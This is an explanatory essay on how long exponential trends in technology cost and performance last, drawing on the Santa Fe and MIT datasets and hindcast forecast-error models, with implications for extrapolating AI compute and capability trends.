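# How long exponential trends in technology performance last, and what that implies for AI

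## What is an exponential performance trend, and what counts as its end?

An exponential trend in technology performance is a run of years in which some measure of a technology improves by about the same percentage each year. Computer chips are the best-known example, but researchers have found similar trends, at very different speeds, in solar panels, plastics, DNA sequencing and beer. Forecasters use these trends to extrapolate. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes extrapolation as fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it into the future. The forecast works if the trend continues. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on extrapolation, so they need to know how long such trends usually last. The historical record can help answer that, but only after researchers decide what to measure and what counts as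 an ending.

### Constant percentages and straight lines

A performance trend is a change over time in some metric, a number for how good or how cheap the technology is. For a computer, the metric could be speed, storage capacity, size or price. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, because that number exists for aluminium and beer as well as for transistors. They concede that this metric is crude. A transistor inside a modern chip differs from the separate component of decades ago, so the unit changes while its price falls.

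If a unit costs $100 and the cost falls 10% a year, it costs $90 after one year and $81 after two, because the second cut is 10% of $90. After ten years it costs $34.87, and after twenty, $12.16. The cuts shrink in dollars, from $10 in the first year to $1.35 in the twentieth, but each is still 10%. The cost halves every 6.6 years, so the amount a dollar buys doubles every 6.6 years. This period is called the doubling time.

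On an ordinary graph, this cost is a curve that flattens as it approaches zero. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it is a straight line. The step from $100 to $10 on that scale is as long as the step from $10 to $1. Solar modules are a similar, real example. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that their cost had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980.

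### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady pace. MIT News gives the popular version, a doubling every 18 months; Farmer and Lafond give two years. The generalised form of Moore's law drops the chips and keeps the shape:

p(t) = p(0)·exp(μt)

Here p(0) is the cost at the start, p(t) is the cost t years later, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. A cost that falls 10% a year has a drift of about −0.105. The time a cost takes to halve is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the size of the drift. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 for transistors and −0.02 for American milk, so the cost of transistors halves in about 1.4 years and the cost of milk in about 35 years.

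Real costs deviate from the trend line, so Farmer and Lafond add a random shock to each year's change. The volatility is the typical size of these shocks, measured by their standard deviation. In their model the shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the starting point for every later year, and the cost has no tendency to return to the old line.

Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from the costs of building aeroplanes, and it leaves the calendar out altogether:

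cost = B·x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production (the total number of units made so far by all producers), B is a constant, and w determines how strongly cost responds to x. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

The two formulas assume different sources of progress. Under Moore's law, progress comes with time, regardless of research spending. Nagy and colleagues call such progress "inexorable". Under Wright's law, it comes with experience, and cumulative production is a proxy for the effort people have put in. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar panel production suddenly starting to grow faster. Wright's law predicts that the panels' cost would then fall faster too, while Moore's law predicts that it would keep falling at the same rate. In most of the historical data, production has grown exponentially,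 so the two formulas predict almost the same costs.

The difference still matters for how long a trend lasts. If Wright's law is right, a steady yearly fall in cost can end because production is growing more slowly, even though each doubling of cumulative production still cuts cost by the same percentage.

### Four events that people call the end

Improvement may continue at a slower rate. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in newly sold AI computing power at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth is still very fast, but extrapolations from the 2023 rate were badly wrong within two years.

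Improvement may also stop completely. The airspeed record of about 3,500 km/h has stood since 1976. In his 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander attributes this to engines that had reached their limit and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better.

A trend can also end by giving way to a faster one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical case studies, includes the production of books in Western Europe, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of printing. We count this as an end because the old trend no longer fits the data, and extending it would underestimate later growth.

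The remaining event is a one-off jump, or discontinuity, in which the level shifts suddenly and the rate of progress may or may not change afterwards. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a metric that had been gaining two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years' progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. Nuclear weapons brought a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

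One series can go through several such changes. In 1956 a British aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress. From then on the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year, up from 16, until it stopped rising in 1976. The trend that began in 1903 could therefore be said to have lasted 53 years, until the rate changed, or 73 years, until the record stopped rising. This trend is not strictly exponential, because the rates are in miles per hour rather than percentages, but exponential trends present the same difficulty.

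### How the tolerance sets the lifetime

The answer also depends on how large a deviation the observer ignores. For example, suppose the cost of a hypothetical component starts at 100 and falls 10% a year for eleven years. In year 12, a new process cuts the cost by 40%, and then it falls 10% a year again through year 20. It falls 7% a year from year 21 to year 27 and 15% a year from year 28 to year 41. It then stays at 0.50 until the records end in year 45.

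Under a strict definition, the trend ends when a jump is worth more than three extra years of progress, or when the rate of progress differs from the original by more than a quarter. Under a lenient definition, it ends only when a jump is worth ten years, or when the rate has doubled or halved. The 40% cut equals 4.8 years of ordinary progress in one year, so it ends the trend only under the strict definition. The same is true of the slowdown, to about 0.7 times the original rate on the logarithmic scale, and the speed-up, to about 1.5 times.

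| Event that counts as the end | Lifetime, strict observer | Lifetime, lenient observer |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 11 years | more than 45 years |
| Slower rate | 20 years | 41 years |
| Faster rate | 27 years | more than 45 years |
| Full stop | 41 years | 41 years |

The two observers have the same data, but their figures for the trend's length range from 11 years to no ending. The choice of baseline also matters. The 15% rate is more than double the 7% falls just before it, so the lenient observer would also have ended the trend in year 27 if those falls had been the baseline.

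Real series can also fall close to the boundary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merged 38 standard tests of AI models into a single scale of capability and searched it for a change of pace. The best models gained 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards, a speed-up of 1.95 times. The paper's threshold was 2, so by its own rule the trend had not broken. A looser rule would have detected the change but would also have raised the risk of false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, the paper's detector still reported one 38% of the time on average.

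Trends can also look smoother over long periods than they are. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examined about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components and followed 29 capabilities in detail. It counted an advance as substantial if the best products improved by more than about 26% from one observed year to the next. Of the episodes of substantial advance, 77.8% lasted a single observed year. The paper points out that a long-run growth rate cannot distinguish many small gains from one big one. Someone who counts every pause between jumps as an end would see such a trend end repeatedly, while someone who fits a line to the whole period might see one long trend.

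Nobody can tell at the time whether a few fast years are the start of a new trend or noise in the old one. As a working rule, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* keeps the expected rate unchanged after one surprising data point and starts a new trend only after two in a row.

### Base rates, hazards and half-seen trends

Once we define an ending, we can estimate a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Nagy and colleagues treat each technology as a draw from one large family whose members differ only in their parameters, so they can use the history of chemicals and aircraft to make inferences about solar panels. How far this is justified depends on how the cases were selected. Their source, the Performance Curve Database, holds whatever cost series the researchers could find. AI Impacts deliberately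 searched for jumps, and warns that the share of its trends with a jump is something like an upper bound for trends in general.

The most useful base rate for a trend's lifetime is the hazard, the chance that a trend ends in the next year given that it has lasted until now. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the average trend lasts 20 years and half end within 14. The hazard can also rise with a trend's age, as it does for people, or fall, which would make an old trend more likely than a young one to last another year.

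The hazard, or the chance that a trend ends in a given year, is hard to estimate because many series are censored, meaning the data stop before we can see the trend end. In the chart of costs that Farmer and Lafond compiled, a whole group of chemicals ends at the same time because the figures come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. It can also be unclear when a trend began. Farmer and Lafond's solar series covers 34 years, but they also cite a price for solar cells from 1956.

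Ignoring censoring makes trends look short-lived. Imagine five series of 12, 15, 18, 25 and 30 years, of which two ended in a real break and three ran out of data. Their average length is 20 years, but this understates the typical lifetime because three of the trends were not observed to end. The series contain two endings in 100 years of observation, a hazard of 2% a year. If the hazard is constant, that implies an average lifetime of 50 years.

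### Forecast error is a different thing from duration

How long a trend will last is a different question from how wrong an extrapolation of it will be in ten years, as the invented component shows. Someone who extended the original 10% line from year 0 to year 45 would have forecast a cost of 0.87, while the actual cost was 0.50. The strict observer counted four endings over that period, but the deviations partly cancelled, so the forecast was off by a factor of 1.7 after a 200-fold fall in cost.

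Forecasts can also have large errors when a trend hasn't ended. Farmer and Lafond estimate the volatility of transistor costs at 0.24. If yearly shocks are independent, the standard deviation over ten years is 0.24 × √10, or about 0.76, on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.1. Even if the trend never broke and a forecaster knew its drift exactly, the forecast would have about a one-in-three chance of being off by more than that factor.

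Most published statistics measure forecast error. Researchers usually calculate it by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data up to some past date and scoring it against what followed. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error typically grows by about 2.5% for each further year of forecast horizon. This helps in planning an investment such as a factory, but it doesn't show how long a trend will last. Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain several clear breaks, which they do not model, so the breaks add to the forecast errors. They conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to spoil forecasting. That could be true whether trends last a very long time or break often but mildly.

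### What AI forecasters want to know

AI forecasts rely especially on two quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The AI time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by 25, and five more years by 3,125. An error in the growth rate therefore often matters much less than an error in how long the growth lasts. Capability forecasts also depend heavily on how long a trend continues. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend by three years and got a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. They called the extrapolation naive, since a slowdown in compute could slow the trend and AI's own contribution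 to AI research could speed it up.

Every exponential must flatten eventually. Alexander collects cases in which forecasters predicted this too early, including energy outlooks that kept expecting solar installation to level off while it went on growing at the same rate. Forecasters fit S-shaped curves to predict when a trend will flatten, but the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the evaluation group METR publishes its measurements, gives this as the reason METR does not use an S-curve.

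A measure may also stop working before the trend ends. METR marks time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set it was using in May 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A series that stops for this reason is censored, like the chemicals of 1972. The difficulty of the tasks can also distort the trend. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and so equal steps on the scale. A bend in the line could therefore come from the tasks rather than the models.

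## Which technologies are in the databases, and which are missing?

Most of the statistics on how steadily technologies improve come from two collections. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, compiled the one on unit costs, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled the one on technical performance. Both are small. Researchers had still tested Moore's and Wright's laws on about 60 technologies, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026).

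### The Performance Curve Database

Béla Nagy and his collaborators built the Performance Curve Database from research articles, government reports, market research and personal communications. They accepted a series if its unit kept the same function throughout, it included production figures as well as a cost or price, and it ran for at least ten years without a gap. For their 2013 paper, 62 technologies qualified, with series spanning 10 to 39 years.

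Each condition excludes some technologies. A product that got cheaper for six years and then disappeared can't be in the database, however good its records. DNA sequencing has had one of the fastest cost declines of any technology, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues had to leave it out of a later sample, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), because they had no production data for it. Requiring a constant unit favours bulk goods like ethylene over products that change as they get cheaper, and the rule is hard to enforce. Farmer and Lafond admit that the television sets in their sample improved greatly in quality, and that little data would remain if they dropped every questionable case.

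Some products had already been filtered out before Nagy's group started collecting data. Lafond and colleagues point out that the series come from experience curves in the published literature and are not a representative sample of products. Someone had to think a product's costs were worth plotting, and people are probably more likely to plot a steadily falling cost than a flat one.

### How 66 technologies became 53

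Farmer and Lafond took the database, added a few series and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. They needed only cost data, so they could include DNA sequencing. Their shortest series, for the sweetener sorbitol, covers 8 years, and their longest, for American milk, covers 79. They then dropped the 13 technologies that did not show a statistically significant average yearly improvement at the 10% level.

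| Sector | Series at the start | Dropped | Kept | Longest series kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and metals | 43 | 4 | 39 | 40 years (primary aluminium and magnesium) |
| Energy | 10 | 6 | 4 | 34 years (solar modules) |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 | 0 | 4 | 38 years (transistors) |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 2 | 79 years (milk) |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 1 | 3 | 22 years (electric ranges, black-and-white televisions) |
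| Genomics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 13 years (DNA sequencing) |

Of the energy technologies, only geothermal power, wind turbines and two kinds of solar technology remained. Those removed included crude oil, motor gasoline, gas-fired power, onshore gas pipelines, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen at a drift of 0.13 a year.

A technology can improve and still fail the test. Brazilian ethanol got cheaper by about 5% a year, but its cost was so volatile that 25 years of data weren't enough to rule out chance. Sodium got cheaper by only about 1% a year and passed, because its cost hardly fluctuated. Of the two series for magnesium, the one with 40 years of data passed and the one with 19 years failed.

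Lafond and colleagues began with the 53 remaining technologies and removed two more, leaving 51. They dropped DNA sequencing because it lacked production data. They dropped electric ranges because production had not grown, which made it impossible to estimate how many units manufacturers had made before the series began.

Dropping technologies that show no significant improvement is reasonable when forecasting technologies that are already improving, but it is a serious problem when estimating a base rate for how long improvement lasts. Suppose that twenty technologies have 20 years of data each, and that sixteen improve throughout while four improve for five years and then stall. Together they have four endings in 340 years of improvement, a hazard of about 1.2% a year. The four that stalled are the most likely to fail a significance test, because their average rates of improvement over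 the full 20 years are low. If all four fail and are dropped, the sample has 320 years of improvement and no endings, so the estimated hazard is zero. Farmer and Lafond ran their test on each full series, so whether a technology counted as improving depended partly on its later years, which a forecaster in the early years could not have seen.

The share of non-improvers also depends on what the collectors included. In this sample it is 13 out of 66, or 20%. But Farmer and Lafond mention in a footnote that they and other collaborators had examined more than a hundred minerals, and that the price of every one had changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. If a hundred minerals were added to the sample and all failed the test, the share would be about two thirds. Although a mineral isn't itself a technology, mining is, and the sample already includes crude oil and aluminium.

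### Why so many chemical series end together

Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept, or nearly three quarters. Many of the chemical series stop with the Boston Consulting Group's 1972 book, so we can't tell from them whether the price of polystyrene, for example, kept falling for decades afterwards or started rising the following year. The price of oil, the raw material for many of these products, roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, so some of the trends could well have broken soon after the data ran out.

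Treating these series as censored works best when the data stopped for a reason unrelated to the trend, and a publication date meets that condition fairly well. The bigger problem is that these chemicals shared an industry and a period of rapid post-war growth, so thirty chemicals that improved through the 1960s are much weaker evidence than thirty technologies from different industries and decades would be.

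The starting dates are no more informative. Lafond and colleagues needed each product's cumulative production, including anything made before the first year of data. They estimated this earlier output by dividing the first year's production by its yearly growth rate, assuming that production had always grown at that rate. The estimate is a little over one times the first year's production for DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, and about 125 times for milk, whose production grew about 0.8% a year. The DRAM series therefore begins close to the start of the technology, while the milk series begins long after people started producing milk.

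### The MIT collection

Christopher Magee's group at MIT measured how well technologies work. It grouped them into technological domains, each a set of artefacts that perform one function using one body of knowledge. Magnetic and optical storage of information, for example, are separate domains. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) analysed 28 domains, and *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that the group had 71 metrics for them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives improvement rates of 3% to 65% a year. Optical transmission of information has the highest rate, wireless transmission improves by about 50% a year, and magnetic storage by about 32%.

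The metrics are "intensive", meaning that they don't rise just because a device is bigger. Storage per cubic centimetre is an intensive metric, unlike total storage. Using these metrics avoids some problems with prices, which can change with profit margins or the cost of raw materials. It also lets the group study technologies that have no production figures.

The group's trends follow the record-breakers in a whole domain. Records can't get worse, unlike the cost of nuclear electricity, which rose. If one product line stalls and a rival design takes over, the domain's trend continues. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, acknowledge that researchers have found S-curves in individual components and product generations, but they regard the flattening as temporary or specific to a firm. That may be the right choice for long-term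 planning, but we should expect longer lifetimes here than in a collection of single products, because some events that would end a product's trend can't end a domain's.

Magee and colleagues found that exponential trends fit the data well in all 28 domains. This is good evidence that improvement is roughly exponential, but weak evidence that its rate stays constant. One of their criteria for a good fit was an r² above 0.7, where r² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for. A perfectly smooth trend whose rate halved midway through the data would still have an r² of about 0.97.

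By 2020 the MIT collection had grown to about 30 domains, but Singh and colleagues say these covered less than 15% of American patents. They also say that researchers have rarely if ever made the necessary long-run measurements in software or clinical medicine. The Santa Fe sample has no software either.

To fill the gaps in the databases, researchers divided 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains and estimated each domain's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network. They calibrated this method on the domains with measured rates. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for client-server software, and most of the fastest domains are software. The estimates are useful for comparing speeds, but they give only one rate per domain and no dates, so they don't show how long trends last.

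### Does pooling solve the problem of survivorship?

Survivorship bias arises when failures drop out of the data. It could enter the Santa Fe sample at several points, including the choice of which experience curves to publish and the significance test. Nagy and colleagues also note that annual production rarely falls much for the technologies in their database. The database therefore contains few products in commercial decline, which are natural places to look for trends that ended.

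Their defence is that using many independent data sets should make the biases random rather than systematic, so that pooling reduces their effect. This is persuasive for measurement errors, which tend to cancel when one source overstates a cost and another understates it. Survivorship bias doesn't cancel, because it removes the same kind of case every time, so a larger sample collected in the same way would have the same bias.

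Farmer and Lafond checked more directly whether their result depends on which technologies they included. They dropped about half of them at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that forecast errors grew with the forecast horizon in much the same way as in the full set. So the result doesn't depend on a few particular technologies. But every random half came from the 53 technologies that had already passed the test for improvement, so the exercise can't show what would happen if the 13 rejected technologies were included, let alone those that never got into the database.

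They also checked whether the longest series dominate the results, because long series allow many more forecasts than short ones. The lengths of the series imply that milk alone supplied about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts in the main test, and that the six longest series together supplied more than half. When they gave every technology equal weight, the findings were qualitatively unchanged.

These checks support the conclusions about forecasting, and adding back technologies that didn't improve might not weaken those conclusions much. Refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond dropped, was among the easiest technologies to forecast in Nagy and colleagues' sample, because a cost that barely changes is easy to extrapolate. However, a flat series could be a trend that has already ended, so leaving it out directly changes estimates of how long trends last.

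### What researchers have added since

The public copy of Farmer and Lafond's cost series, Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), covers 1929 to 2013. Its last update, in December 2023, added no later years.

A broader successor is planned but had not appeared by August 2026, when INET Oxford, the economics institute at Oxford University where Farmer and Lafond work, still described it as future work. Through its programme on forecasting technological change, the institute plans to create a public resource, hosted by Our World in Data and focused on the energy transition and the spread and performance of AI.

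The large new data sets of 2026 are narrower. M'Hamdi and Jeong's component catalogue is far bigger than the Santa Fe database, but it covers only electronics. Baumgärtner and Farmer assembled about 20,000 data points on the cost of renewable energy, all on solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. These data let us see what happened to the two technologies after the older series stopped.

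Farmer and Lafond's 34-year series on solar modules ended in 2013, but modules continued to get cheaper, so the trend lasted longer than the series. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the price decline at about 12% a year since 1990.

Wind power is less encouraging. The older sample contains a 20-year series for Danish wind turbines, which passes the test for improvement. But a wind farm also needs foundations, grid connections, permits and labour, and Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the costs of these have not declined on average in almost three decades. They expect the total cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour even if turbines keep getting cheaper. A database of components can therefore show continued improvement while the cost of the whole system levels off.

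### What the data can tell us about duration

The 53 series contain about 1,000 years of observations in total, with a median length of 15 years. They show that improvement over a decade or two is common in many industries, at least among technologies that people tracked. A few series, such as those for transistors and DRAM, are much longer. But only milk has more than 40 years of data, so we can learn little from the sample about how often a trend that has lasted 40 years continues to 60.

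We also can't easily search a typical series for breaks. One of the series for low-density polyethylene has the median length of 15 years, with a drift of −0.08 and a volatility of 0.08. If its rate of improvement had halved midway, from 0.08 to 0.04, the difference in rate between the two halves would have been about as large as its standard error. We therefore couldn't distinguish the change from noise, even though it would double the time needed for the next halving of cost.

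To measure lifetimes, researchers need series that continue well past the end of progress. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) has eleven series in which periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, but it identifies the stops by eye and presents the series as examples of stopping. The Santa Fe and MIT collections are biased towards technologies that kept improving, so an unbiased estimate of the hazard probably lies between the estimates from these two kinds of source.

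## How wrong do simple extrapolations turn out to be?

The databases provide much better evidence on how far forecasts miss than on how long trends last, because hindcasting (making forecasts from past data and checking them against what followed) turns a few dozen cost series into thousands of tests. Farmer and Lafond ran such tests and derived a formula for the expected size of the errors. The formula implies that a ten-year forecast of solar module costs has about a two-in-three chance of being right to within a factor of two.

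### A random walk with drift

The formula for Farmer and Lafond's model, in which shocks accumulate from year to year, is:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The shocks average zero, and K is their volatility. To make a forecast, one estimates the drift by averaging the past yearly changes in log cost, then adds it to the latest log cost once for each year ahead. The estimate depends only on the first and last costs and the number of years between them, so if a cost went from $100 to $60 in five years, the estimated drift is −0.10 per year.

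Forecasters traditionally fitted a straight line to log costs and extended it to predict future costs. That method treats each deviation from the line as temporary. If a silicon shortage pushes the price of solar modules 30% above the line this year, the forecast for next year is back on the line. In a random walk, the deviation is permanent, so the forecast falls at the usual rate from this year's higher price.

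Nagy and colleagues fitted lines to past data, which can make a forecast start well away from the latest price. Their data for solar electricity ended in 2009, after more expensive materials had raised prices for some years, so their forecast drops sharply in its first year. They defended the drop by saying that industry experts expected the price rise to be short-lived.

A fitted line also oddly implies that, if we knew the line exactly, we could forecast twenty years ahead as accurately as one year ahead. In a random walk, uncertainty grows with the horizon. Most of the cost series are too short to test the two models against each other statistically, so Farmer and Lafond mainly compare how accurately they forecast. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

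### Two sources of error

A random-walk forecast can miss because new shocks arrive or because the estimated drift was inaccurate. Let τ be the forecast horizon in years and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

Over τ years there are τ new shocks, each with variance K². If they are independent, their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast uses this estimate τ times over, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives:

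variance of the error in log cost = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term would remain even if we knew the true drift. The second shrinks as the record gets longer, but it grows with the square of the horizon. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and over longer horizons, most of the error comes from not knowing the drift. With 33 past changes and a ten-year horizon, the expression in brackets is 10 + 3, or 13. With five past changes, it is 10 + 20, or 30.

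The forecaster also has to estimate K, which adds a lot of uncertainty when the record is short. The errors therefore follow Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

The formula assumes that one year's shock tells us nothing about the next. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, a pattern called positive autocorrelation. Part of the reason may be that many of the figures are averages over a whole year, and averaging a random walk in this way makes neighbouring changes look alike. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each yearly change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The variance becomes:

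K²·A*/(1 + θ²), where A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

When shocks partly repeat, they cancel out less often, so the cost wanders further from its expected path. Farmer and Lafond set θ, which measures this repetition, to 0.63 for all technologies. With a reasonably long record and a horizon of ten years or more, this value nearly doubles the variance of the forecast error and makes the typical error about 35% to 40% larger.

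### A ten-year forecast for solar modules

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond use 33 yearly changes to estimate that the log cost drifts by −0.10 a year, with a volatility of 0.15. Ten years of this drift lower the log cost by 1.0, which multiplies the cost by 0.37. The median forecast for 2023 is therefore $0.30 per watt in 2013 dollars, with or without the correction for autocorrelation.

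| | Independent shocks | Autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log cost | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Median price in 2023 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Range with about a 68% chance | $0.18 to $0.52 | $0.15 to $0.62 |
| Range with about a 95% chance | $0.10 to $0.89 | $0.07 to $1.29 |

Even with such a strong trend, the corrected forecast gives about an 8% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2023 than in 2013. Farmer and Lafond put the chance at roughly 5% for 2030. It falls over longer horizons because the expected price decline grows faster than the forecast error.

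### Thousands of forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They used six consecutive years of a technology's costs, which give five yearly changes, to forecast the cost in every later year of the series. Then they moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts across 53 technologies, and 6,391 of those forecasts were for 20 years ahead or less. They chose such a short window to get as many tests as possible, and a real forecaster would use more data.

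Raw forecast errors for different technologies aren't comparable, since the cost of transistors fluctuates about twelve times as much as the cost of milk. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the volatility estimated from the past data used for that forecast, and then by how much errors should grow at that horizon. If all technologies follow the same kind of random walk, the rescaled errors should have the same distribution for every product and horizon. The distributions were roughly the same, and close to the predicted Student's t distribution.

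The version with independent shocks failed this test, because the actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. With θ set to 0.63, the predictions matched the data within sampling error at every horizon from one to twenty years. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, they got about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence for how errors grow with the horizon, since one value of θ had to fit all twenty horizons, but weaker evidence for the overall size of the errors, which that value was chosen to reproduce.

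The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 may exist only because short series give poor estimates of autocorrelation. Alternatively, something else, such as occasional changes in drift, may have made the forecasts worse.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency to predict too much or too little progress in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. At longer horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. Few series are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead, so this is only weak evidence that some trends slow down as they age.

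Farmer and Lafond also tested more directly whether trends are stable, by varying how much past data they used to make forecasts. If drifts changed every few years, adding older data would make the forecasts worse. When they lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, the errors shrank roughly as they should if the drift were constant. Extending the window to 35 changes gave similar results, but only five technologies had enough data.

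### Faster technologies are more volatile

Technologies whose costs fall faster also have costs that fluctuate more. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement rate, measured in log cost. This linear relation accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. They knew of no reason to expect it in advance, but suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

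The relation and the error formula together give a typical forecast error for a technology improving at any rate. The table assumes a ten-year forecast based on 33 past changes, with autocorrelated shocks.

| Yearly improvement in log cost | Volatility from the fitted line | Typical error, as a factor | Typical error, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (like milk) | 0.04 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
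| 0.10 (like solar modules) | 0.10 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.50 (like transistors) | 0.40 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

For a technology that improves quickly, a forecast can be off by a factor of seven on cost but only about four years on the date the technology reaches a given cost. For one that improves slowly, the cost forecast will be close, but the date is much harder to predict.

These are averages, and individual technologies can be far from the line. Solar modules have a volatility of 0.15, which is 50% higher than the line implies, while transistors have a volatility of 0.24, well below the line. There are also very few cases at the fast end, with only five of the 53 technologies improving by more than 0.12 a year: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Training compute for AI has been growing faster than any of these improved, so applying the relation to it means extrapolating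 beyond the data.

### Why a broken trend can pass for an ordinary error

Farmer and Lafond conclude from these hindcasts that breaks in a trend don't spoil forecasting. The hindcasts include every forecast, whether or not the trend had changed. But a trend can end without producing an unusual error.

If a technology has a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.10, and a forecast looks 20 years ahead from five yearly changes, the expression in brackets is 20 + 400/5, or 100. The standard deviation of the error is then 1.0, even without autocorrelation. If the rate of improvement halves immediately after the forecast and never recovers, cost falls by 63% over the 20 years instead of the forecast 86%. On the logarithmic scale the forecast is off by 1.0, exactly one standard deviation. An error of that size is not unusual, even though the trend, judged by its rate, ended in the first year.

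A longer record would help, but even with 33 past changes, the same halving would produce an error of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The formula allows for such large errors over long horizons that even quite serious breaks in a trend can fall within the expected range. Researchers therefore have to look for breaks directly to learn how often trends change.

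### How the solar forecasts turned out

Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household-scale solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They estimated that electricity from industrial-scale systems would cost about two thirds as much, which implies 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8 cents.

We can estimate the outcome from two published figures. Farmer and Lafond used an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of 17.7 cents as a global value for 2013. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar costs fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. At that rate, 17.7 cents in 2013 would have fallen to 5.7 cents by 2020. This is close to the household forecast and somewhat above the industrial one, but within the range for both.

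The same calculation for modules takes the price from $0.82 in 2013 to about $0.26 in 2020. Farmer and Lafond's model gives a median of $0.41 for 2020, with a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.23 and $0.73. So the price fell faster than the median forecast but stayed within that range. The $0.26 figure is rough, because the 15% refers to complete solar systems. Modules had been getting cheaper faster than the rest of the system, so the true module price was probably no higher than $0.26.

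The 2030 forecasts for solar power can't be checked yet. Nagy and colleagues expected 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The actual cost will probably fall within a range that wide, and success with one technology can't validate a forecasting method. Forecasters also favor solar power as an example partly because its costs kept falling.

### Experts and energy models did worse

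Even with errors of a factor of two, simple extrapolations have often been more accurate than the alternatives. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested trend models against expert elicitations for six energy technologies. Expert elicitations are structured surveys that ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. The researchers gave the trend models only data up to various past years and scored all the forecasts against costs in 2019.

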